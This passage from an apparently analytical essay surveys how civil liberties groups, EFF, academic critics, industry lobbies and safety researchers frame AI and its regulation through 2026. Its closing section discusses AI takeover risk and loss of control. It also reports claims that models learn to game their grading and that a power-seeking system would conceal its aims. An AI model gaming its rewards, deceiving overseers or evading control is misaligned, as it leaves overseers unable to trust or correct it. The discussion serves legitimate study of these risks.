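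The 34.7 per cent figure is an error rate for guessing someone's sex, which is a different task from identifying them in a police search. The best tests of identification come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that evaluates software sent in by companies. The Federation of American Scientists reports that errors in matching two good photographs fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. With mugshots, the best system failed to find the right person in about one of every 2,000 searches of a gallery of 1.6 million pictures.

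The remaining errors are unevenly distributed across groups, especially false positives, in which software mistakes two different people for the same person. Among the ten best systems in March 2025, the false positive rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. The chief scientist of a leading company told the Federation of American Scientists that the gap between racial groups in practice is closer to 1.5 times.

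Both figures could be correct, because the gap depends on the software and on whose photos are in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives one example in which the false positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times that for Eastern European women, and another in which no group's rate is more than three times that for Eastern European women. The test database held over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to confuse them, but that could explain only a small part of a 200-fold gap. In 2019, NIST found that a few very accurate search systems had no detectable gap in false positives, according to a summary on Explore AI Ethics (2019).

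A twofold difference in error rates between groups would hardly matter if software made only one or two mistakes in a billion searches, but police searches are nowhere near that accurate. NIST's test images are much better than a typical frame from a security camera, and even switching from mugshots to visa photos and kiosk pictures made the best system miss about 18 times as many matches.

In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. At a lower setting, which accepts weaker resemblances as matches, the false positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people, Eastern Eye reported. For Black women it was 9.9 per cent, so about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database would have wrongly matched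 her to someone else.

Police had known about the bias in their facial recognition technology for over a year. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully argued against a corrective measure because it left them with fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" not to have heard earlier.

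This episode supports the civil liberties groups' picture better than any laboratory test, because the software had a known fault and a partial remedy, and the institution using it chose to accept the fault rather than use the remedy. However, the Home Office says it has since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. If that is right, engineers can fix unequal error rates, and a campaign based only on those rates would soon have nothing left to demand.

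### What the groups want

Most of the groups' demands correspond to something that went wrong in the Williams case. Detroit had no policy on face recognition when its police requested the search that picked him out. An impact assessment, a documented review of how a system may harm the people it is used on, would have made the department consider blurry photos and contaminated lineups beforehand. Notice, a duty to tell people that a system helped decide their case, would have let his lawyer question the match. A right of appeal would have let someone with the power to reject the evidence review it.

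The groups want similar protections in hiring, housing, education and health care. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* quoted Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference, who warned in June 2026 that "faulty AI systems" could "supercharge discrimination at massive scale". A biased hiring program can turn down applicants at every company that buys it, not just those who apply to one manager's office.

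An assessment has to cover how an institution uses a system as well as the software. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters from 2012 to 2020, mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Staff acted on bad matches and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Even software with the same error rates for everyone would have led to more wrongful accusations of Black and Asian customers, because the cameras scanned more of them. Federal regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

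A face recognition system's settings also affect its errors. When the ACLU tested Amazon's service, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80 per cent, when its documentation recommended 99 per cent for police work. The ACLU answered that selling a product with that default and so little guidance was itself dangerous. Both had a point. If a police department had to document its settings before using the service, it would at least have to choose a threshold.

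Adding a human reviewer is less of a safeguard than it sounds. The Federation of American Scientists points out that facial recognition software is often better than people at comparing faces and tends to fail on the hardest cases, where a reviewer will probably fail too. The Detroit agreement sensibly addresses this by requiring evidence that doesn't depend on the person's face.

Some groups want to ban certain uses altogether, for two reasons. The first is that mistakes do too much damage, an argument that weakens as the software improves. The second is that a government able to identify everyone at a demonstration has too much power over them, and that power grows as the software improves.

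### Bans in the EU AI Act

The campaign for bans got furthest in Europe. According to Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act*, about 80 organisations joined the Reclaim Your Face coalition, and in 2023 the European Parliament voted for most of what they wanted, despite late opposition from its largest centre-right group. National governments then negotiated exceptions. European Civic Forum's *Packed with loopholes* lists the final law's main prohibitions, which took effect in February 2025.

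| Practice | What campaigners wanted | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition by police in public places | A complete ban | Bans it, with exceptions such as finding missing people and suspects in serious crimes |
| Face searches of recorded footage from public places | A ban | Allows them as a "high-risk" use, with extra duties |
| Emotion recognition | A ban that included police and border guards | Bans it in workplaces and education, with medical and safety exceptions |
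| Using biometric data to infer race or sexuality | A ban | Bans it, with an exception for law enforcement |
| Collecting faces from the internet or security cameras to build a search database | A ban | Bans untargeted collection |
| Exporting systems that are illegal in the EU | A ban | Allows it |

Most of the exceptions benefit police and border authorities, whose power over people most worried the campaigners. Truthout reported that EDRi's Ella Jakubowska said it was "hard to be excited" about the first EU law to take steps towards legalising live face recognition in public. Aszódi (2024) listed "many missed opportunities" in *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*, written for AlgorithmWatch, another coalition member.

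EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* nevertheless celebrates the Act for accepting that some AI systems are incompatible with a democratic society, a principle that industry and conservative legislators had resisted. That principle has already proved useful. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, amendments passed in 2026 added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026.

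For high-risk uses, the Act requires measures such as risk management and human oversight, and many public bodies must also assess the effects on people's rights. These rules come closest to the groups' procedural demands, but they are not yet in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the same amendments postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.

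### AI as a tool for expression

EFF's picture of AI grew out of an argument about encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, to get a licence before publishing a program he had written. EFF backed his lawsuit, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges agreed that his source code was protected speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules.

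If code is speech, then a licence to publish an AI model looks like a licence to publish a book. EFF prefers laws that punish people who use AI for fraud, harassment or discrimination, and that leave the writing and sharing of software alone. It also regards training a model as fair use, like the copying that search engines and scholars do to analyse text. If developers needed permission for all the text they train on, the companies with the largest archives and the most money would find it easiest to get. EFF opposed AB 412, a California bill on disclosing training material, partly because of the burden on small developers.

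People who picture AI as an instrument of speech think of a person at a keyboard, while the ACLU's clients encounter AI through a police officer with a printout. The same people can hold both pictures. The ACLU has also defended free speech for a century, and EFF also campaigns for bans on government face recognition. The two pictures conflict when a rule meant to restrain a powerful institution also applies to individuals. For example, the EU's new ban on systems that generate intimate images covers putting them on the market as well as using them, whereas a strict version of EFF's approach would target the person who made the image.

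The comparison with Bernstein fits AI source code better than it fits trained models. Bernstein wrote his program to explain an idea to other mathematicians, who could read it. A trained model consists mostly of billions of numbers that no one wrote or can read in that way. Courts may still protect a model's publication, but they would need a reason other than source code being a language.

### The stochastic parrots paper

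EFF wants to protect the person who speaks through a machine, whereas the most influential academic critique of language models starts from the worry that there may be no speaker. That critique, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" twenty months before ChatGPT appeared. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru had co-written *Gender Shades*. Gebru had led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, who signed the paper with a joke pseudonym. Gebru left Google in a dispute over the paper. Gebru called the departure a firing, while Google called it a resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell soon afterwards.

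Bender and colleagues argue that a language model has no access to meaning. In their account, a language pairs forms, such as sounds or letters, with meanings. A model learns by predicting words from the words around them, so its training data contains only forms. Models were already doing well on tests of language understanding, but the paper cites experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions and found that the models had relied on them.

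On this account, machine output still seems meaningful because people who read a text imagine a writer who wants to tell them something, even when they know nothing about the writer. Fluent text from a machine sets off the same habit, so the reader supplies the intention and coherence is "in the eye of the beholder".

The step from "trained only on forms" to "no access to meaning" is doubtful. Text contains much information about the world, and a system might have to reconstruct some of it to predict the next word well. The experiments the paper cites used BERT, a 2018 Google model, and similar systems. It is harder to describe a 2026 system that proves new theorems as having no access to meaning.

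Much of the paper is about other things, including the environmental harm from training language models. An earlier estimate put the emissions from one elaborate training procedure at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for an average person. The paper asks whether people in the Maldives, who may lose their islands to rising seas, should bear the environmental harm from English-language models when nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi.

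Another is the text that goes into the models. A data set can be enormous and still leave most people out. OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men. The makers of another data set excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex. This would also have removed pages written by and for gay people. Models trained on such material pick up its prejudices, and when a data set is too big to document, nobody can tell which ones. The paper therefore recommends collecting only as much data as the developers can afford to document.

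The paper also warned that synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being responsible for its truth. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, so the police had no hint from it that it was wrong.

The paper mostly advises researchers and contains very little about legislation. Still, many of the policies people associate with it would make sense even if its claim about meaning were false. Prejudice in the training data is a problem whether a model understands it or merely repeats it, and electricity costs the same either way. A developer's liability also does not depend on what its product understands, since employers are often liable for employees who understand what they are doing.

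The claim matters more for the paper's advice on research. If bigger models only get better at manipulating forms, money spent on them in the hope of machine understanding is wasted. The claim also matters for anyone who uses "parrot" to argue that language models will never be capable enough to be dangerous in new ways. That conclusion goes beyond the claim about meaning and would need separate evidence about what the systems can do.

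The researchers are also separate from the organisations that share their concerns. The ACLU did not need a theory of language to win the Williams settlement, since face recognition software is not a language model and the case was about a bad match and careless police work. Gebru co-wrote both *Gender Shades* and the parrots paper, so their arguments are easy to confuse, but someone could reject everything the parrots paper says about meaning and still want Detroit's rules.

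### The reply to the pause letter

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed the letter. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied three days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.

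They agreed with some of the letter, including its call for watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, which their own paper had raised. But they accused the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary "powerful digital minds". In their view, this distracted from existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft" and the concentration of power in a few companies. They thought talking about AI as a mind also let those companies off too lightly, and wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

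The reply is much more specific about law than the 2021 paper. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people AI affects to have a say, including migrants facing automated border controls, gig workers, and artists whose work companies had taken. The unions want disclosure too, mainly so that writers and artists can ask for payment, whereas "Stochastic Parrots" had called for documentation so that people could find and reduce bias.

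Despite the hostile tone, the two sides agreed on more than watermarks. Both thought that companies were racing to build larger models and that society could choose to stop them. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had questioned the need for larger models two years before the letter asked for a pause.

Their point about accountability is sound, and it holds for dangerous systems as well as unreliable ones. If an AI system breaks into a hospital's computers, a court should hold the people who built and deployed it responsible, whatever went on inside the machine. But knowing who is responsible does not tell us how likely such a break-in is. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without knowing what a king is, so even if they are right that AI systems lack understanding, that is little reassurance about what those systems might do.

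## Industry lobbies: AI as a general-purpose tool and a national asset

Marc Andreessen, one of the AI industry's best-known investors, agrees with Bender and Gebru that an AI system has no mind of its own. But he mostly blames users for harm, whereas they hold the system's builders responsible. He wants governments to let developers build as fast as they can.

### Andreessen's essay

Andreessen helped write Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that owns stakes in many AI start-ups. In June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, a nearly 7,000-word essay. He wrote that AI is "quite possibly the most important" and best thing civilisation has ever created, as Shin (2023) reported for Fortune. Andreessen later told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived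 in Washington (Shin, 2023).

Andreessen describes AI as a computer program, made of mathematics and code, that people write, own and control. He argues that it has no goals and no wish to kill anyone because it is not alive, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He credits human intelligence with medicine, science and most of what makes life comfortable, so he expects machines that add to it to improve nearly everything. He imagines an AI tutor for every child and an AI collaborator for every scientist.

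Marc Andreessen accepts that criminals will use AI. But robbing a bank or making a biological weapon is already a crime, so he would have the police enforce existing law and use AI themselves to catch offenders. The risk he takes most seriously is that China will get ahead in AI. His firm says in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023) that he believes the free market should decide the future of AI.

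Andreessen compared supporters of AI regulation to the Baptists and bootleggers who supported Prohibition in the United States. The Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol did harm, while the bootleggers made money from selling it illegally. He cast the heads of large AI companies as the bootleggers, because they would gain from a licensing system that start-ups could not get through. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the Senate for a licensing system three weeks earlier.

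The essay's weakest inference is that AI has no goals because it is not alive. A guided missile is not alive either, but it changes course to follow a moving target. Whether AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them depends on how they behave. The point about existing law is stronger for fraud than for biological weapons, since a court can order a fraudster to repay the money but can do nothing for people who have died in an epidemic.

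### Rules on uses

Andreessen's firm, a16z, sums up its legal position as "regulate use, not development", a slogan its lobbyists explain in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. Under a law that regulates use, a prosecutor could charge someone who clones a pensioner's voice to steal from her family. The company that made the voice software would not have to test it or ask permission before releasing it.

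The venture capital firm a16z calls start-ups "Little Tech". Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) told the White House in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* that these companies matter to America's ability to compete in AI. A large developer can spread the cost of compliance lawyers over billions of dollars in sales, while a start-up with ten employees may not be able to afford one. This is a good argument against requiring every developer to have a licence, but a weak one against California's SB 53, which spares small developers its heaviest duties.

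TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, asked the White House to dispel the "myth" that AI is unregulated, and wanted the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to use their existing powers. A bank that refuses loans on racial grounds breaks the law whether a clerk or a program makes the decision. But somebody has to discover what the program did, and applicants who receive a standard refusal letter cannot compare it with everyone else's. The notices and impact assessments that civil liberties groups want would help with this. Because these are rules on uses, someone who thinks of AI as a tool could consistently support them.

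IBM has come closest to doing so. Christina Montgomery, then its chief privacy officer, testified at the same Senate hearing as Altman in May 2023. She asked for "precision regulation", with stricter rules for riskier uses, and opposed regulating the technology itself. IBM mostly sells software and consulting to other businesses, so it naturally focuses on particular uses.

Google made a related argument to the White House in 2025, writing that a developer often cannot see what its customers do with a model and that the customers are usually better placed to manage the risks. This is sensible for a model that one customer uses to sort job applications and another uses to write birthday cards. It is less convincing when customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, where the developer can look for misuse and close accounts. The argument is also weak for flaws that affect every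 customer, such as a tendency to ignore instructions.

### A national asset

The White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025 gave companies a reason to describe AI as a source of national strength. According to Just Security, the replies from business and other organisations converged on energy, export controls and preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws. OpenAI, Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, all supported preemption.

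Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, opened the company's submission with a line from President Trump about sustaining America's "global dominance". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI wanted "the freedom to innovate in the national interest". Under its proposal, companies would work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and this partnership would replace "overly burdensome state laws". In its own summary, OpenAI (2025) called for "freedom of intelligence", meaning people's freedom to use AI and benefit from it as it advances.

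The case for one federal rulebook rests on interstate commerce as well as on China. a16z asks readers to imagine a messaging app that has to work differently in Florida and California, and a user from Pennsylvania whose app changes at each state border. It adds that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Conflicting state rules about what an app may do would be a real nuisance. Disclosure rules for frontier models are different, because a safety plan that a developer publishes for California can be read in every state.

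The picture of AI as a national asset leads to two conflicting export policies. One is to guard the asset with export limits, such as the tight controls OpenAI wanted on AI chips bound for China, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption*. The other is to spread American AI so widely that other countries come to depend on it. In Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, Lehane compared this to 1944, when the United States built the world's financial system around the dollar.

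Where a company stands between the two depends a good deal on what it sells. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, argued that export controls would push Chinese customers towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power around the world, both objected to a January 2025 rule that capped chip exports to many friendly countries. Anthropic, which doesn't sell chips, asked the government to tighten that rule. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

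OpenAI also used China to argue against the unions' demand for consent and payment. It asked the government to secure Americans' "freedom to learn from AI" by letting developers train on copyrighted material, and warned that the country might otherwise lose its lead. Google made a similar request, based on fair use and exceptions for analysing text and data. If Chinese developers train on whatever they can find, a consent rule would put American ones at some disadvantage. But that isn't a reason for writers and actors to bear the cost of a national policy. The government could let developers use the material without consent and still make them pay for it, just as it compensates landowners when it takes their land for a railway.

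By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) was attributing the United States' lead in AI to "chips, data, talent and energy". It asked for 100 gigawatts of new power capacity a year, noting that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51. It also welcomed federal steps to streamline state procedures that slow the building of energy projects. The request for power capacity depends more than the industry's other demands on the picture of AI as a national asset, because hardly anyone would build power stations on that scale for an ordinary office tool.

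The argument that regulation would help China get ahead works only if a rule would slow developers appreciably. A licence that takes a year to obtain probably would, but publishing a safety plan would not, because it costs very little compared with training a frontier model. A government that thinks of AI as a national asset may also want to decide who can use it. The export controls imposed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026 are an example.

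### Open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. a16z argues that such models will become the infrastructure of the world's AI, and that whoever supplies them will influence the norms built into everything that runs on them. It worries that China will be the supplier. By its count, 80 per cent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. It also reports that the Qwen models, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, became the most widely adopted open family in January 2026.

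a16z adds that open Chinese models handled as much as 30 per cent of all AI use in some weeks of 2025. That figure comes from a study with OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among many models. Its data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, so the true share was probably much lower.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made the infrastructure argument in 2024 by comparing open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers. He was frank that openness suits Meta, which earns its money from advertising and so, unlike OpenAI, loses little by giving a model away. Investors in start-ups also benefit, because their companies can build on a free model instead of paying a larger competitor for access.

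Industry lobbies want the law not to hold developers of open models responsible for what strangers do with their copies. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot switch it off or see who is using it, which is one reason companies opposed SB 1047. The view of AI as a tool suits open models well, because only the user can prevent misuse after release. But that is also a reason to test a model carefully before release. It still applies if models are compared to infrastructure, since governments inspect bridges before they open. Zuckerberg himself wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

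### How the companies differ

The companies' positions differ enough that "the industry" is often a misleading phrase.

| Company | Main source of income | What it has asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Stakes in start-ups | Laws on harmful uses; one federal standard; freedom to publish open-weight models |
| Meta | Advertising | Protection for open-weight models; training as fair use |
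| IBM | Business software and consulting | Rules that depend on the risk of each use; no licences |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and office software | Easier exports to friendly countries; in 2023, licences for the most capable models |
| Google | Advertising and cloud computing | Preemption; training as fair use; responsibility for misuse with those who deploy a model |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and access to its models | In 2025, a voluntary partnership in place of state laws; in 2026, mandatory tests |
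| Anthropic | Access to its models | Government testing of powerful models; tighter chip controls |

Anthropic departs furthest from the view of AI as a tool. In its 2025 submission, it predicted that by late 2026 or early 2027 AI systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. It also saw AI as a national asset and, like OpenAI, asked for a great deal of new electricity. But it thought AI might be dangerous in itself and that someone other than the maker should check it, so it wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or American, for dangers to national security.

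OpenAI and Anthropic earn money in much the same way but made quite different requests in 2025, so a company's source of income doesn't explain everything it asks for.

### An ordinary tool and a superintelligence

Critics accuse AI companies of telling regulators that AI is an ordinary tool while telling investors that it will transform the world. Andreessen made both claims in one essay, writing that AI is no more alive than a toaster and at least as important as electricity.

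OpenAI has warned its investors in terms that the maker of an ordinary product would not use. It told them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be difficult to know what role money would play after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In July 2025, on the day Meta reported its quarterly results, Zuckerberg said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "in sight".

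The companies usually reply that a tool can be transformative. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called AI "the electricity of our age" in January 2025. Electricity changed almost every job and household without having goals of its own, and governments made rules for its use in factories, kitchens and railways as people began using it there.

This answers the charge as critics usually put it, because a tool can be transformative. But a company that plans to sell "autonomous" systems, which work without supervision, cannot also rely on the user's supervision to keep them safe. Electricity is also an awkward comparison because governments regulate power stations and wiring as well as what people plug in.

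A better reply would be that today's products are tools, that autonomous ones may come later, and that legislators should wait for evidence before regulating them. Some companies may sincerely believe this. But someone would still have to notice when products become autonomous, and outsiders can hardly do that without developers' test results and incident reports. Legislators who accept this argument therefore still have a reason to demand disclosure now.

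Alternatively, the talk of superintelligence may be the exaggeration, since companies raising billions of dollars have an obvious motive for it. By late 2026, however, OpenAI was making the same predictions to governments and asking for rules that would restrict its own products.

### How positions moved in 2026

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, eighteen months after it had offered a voluntary partnership. Lehane's list, which Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, sets out, included:

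- common testing protocols and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents
- monitoring for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
- alignment tests that a model must pass before deployment

These rules apply to models, and the last two make sense only if a model can act against its makers' wishes. OpenAI also backed four California bills, on issues including independent evaluation and screening for biological threats, and the governor signed two of them that week. The company calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states create a common standard that Congress later adopts nationally. It had already pushed in Sacramento to strengthen a safety law it had originally opposed.

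Stanciuc comments that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Andreessen would call OpenAI's request bootlegging, since the company can afford independent assessors more easily than most of its rivals. That may be true, but the tests could still be useful, and a legislature could exempt small developers, as California did. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also been funding a campaign to override the state laws his company now praised, a more awkward conflict that Stan (2026) describes in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*.

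Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and incident reports across countries, with the United States in the lead. OpenAI also confirmed that it was building an automated AI researcher. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that the proposal covered self-improving AI and came days before Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council.

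On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still wanted to keep building smarter AI but called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reasoning that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if its makers had aligned it perfectly.

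This company's position is far from treating AI as an ordinary appliance like a toaster. The proposal depends on rival developers accepting the same limits and on someone being able to measure how far a system exceeds people. This will be hard to measure, because a system can be far better than every mathematician at mathematics and still worse than an ordinary office manager at running an office.

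On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had unilaterally delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The delay set Anthropic back against its competitors but benefited everyone else only slightly. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

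A longer delay would probably require several companies to slow down together, and competitors who agree to restrict what they produce may break antitrust law. AI companies have asked for an exemption so they can discuss safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for the talks. An exemption could protect a genuine safety agreement or companies that wanted less competition, and outsiders might not be able to tell which for some time.

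Even Andreessen's firm, a16z, now accepts some rules that cover more than how AI is used. Its roadmap for federal legislation starts with punishing harmful uses, but also includes protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks and a national transparency standard for models. States could still police harmful uses within their borders, and the federal government would take the lead on AI development.

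### Money in the 2026 midterms

The companies' disagreement also reached the November 2026 elections through super PACs, American political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that Brockman and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors.

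Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, was founded a few months later to oppose it. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

Federal filings up to 11 November show that Leading the Future's network spent $36.0 million on candidates and Public First's network spent $26.8 million, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*. A tracker run by the writer Molly White, which covers all AI super PACs, puts their spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts donations instead, and finds that AI companies and their leaders had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not name their donors. Cryptocurrency funds spent $170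 million, more than either AI network, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

More than a third of the two networks' spending went on one candidate, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future's network spent $8.2 million opposing him, and Public First's network spent $15.0 million supporting him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

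After that both networks were more cautious. A week before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Two funds linked to Leading the Future spent the most on one such race in South Carolina, where they put $4.8 million behind the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. A letter to the White House had made the demand for infrastructure sound patriotic, but it was much less popular with people who might live next to a data centre.

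Some donors had already left. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, wrote that Brockman would not give the rest of the $50 million he and his wife had promised. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that an adviser to the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted donating. They blamed the fund's decline partly on anger among OpenAI staff, but mainly on its opposition to regulation, which recent incidents with rogue AI systems had made untenable.

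The results provide little evidence of whether voters share the industry's picture of AI, because the advertisements often didn't present it. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's network backed both men. It also spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

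## Safety researchers: AI as an agent that may escape control

Three weeks before OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence, Paul Christiano, a member of its foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and later founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots". He said anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military, as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his estimate for the next year as about 10 per cent.

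Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who put it at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who put it below 1 per cent.

Safety researchers worry mostly about agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes an artificial agent roughly as a system that has goals and beliefs about the outside world and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. It need not be alive or conscious. A chatbot that answers a single question hardly qualifies, but a user can give the same model an objective, have it write a plan, and connect it to software that carries out the plan and returns the results.

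Definitions of loss of control vary. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a strict one, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's code of practice covers any risk from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). A model that ignored a stop command for an hour might meet the EU definition but not the stricter one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries, which is a problem for legislators who want companies to report such events.

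The usual argument for taking the danger seriously has four premises. Training shapes a system's behavior but does not determine its goals. Almost any goal gives a capable system some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Systems may become capable faster than people learn to check them. Some failures may be irreversible.

### Training rewards behaviour

Developers train a modern AI system by letting it attempt many tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting billions of internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They do not write its goals directly. Two systems with different goals will get the same score if those goals lead to the same behaviour during training.

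Training a system with a score can go wrong because the score measures the wrong thing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick when it let go, so it learned to stand the red brick on end and drop it. Training can also fail when the score is right but the system learns something that merely coincided with success. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

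Christiano thinks something similar is happening to today's models. According to Shivaune Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), training rewards them for high scores rather than for helping people, and they are learning to game the grading.

Thorstad, a philosopher who is sceptical of the whole argument, replies that the Lego and key examples involve very simple systems, whereas a language model trained on much of human knowledge understands what people mean. As an informal check, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

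That is a good answer to the fear that a superintelligence would be too literal-minded to know what "cure cancer" means. It is a weaker answer to the first premise, because training also rewards good replies to ethics questions, so a system with quite different goals would have reason to give the same replies. Thorstad concedes in the same paper that a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to tell them.

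### Why almost any goal favours staying switched on

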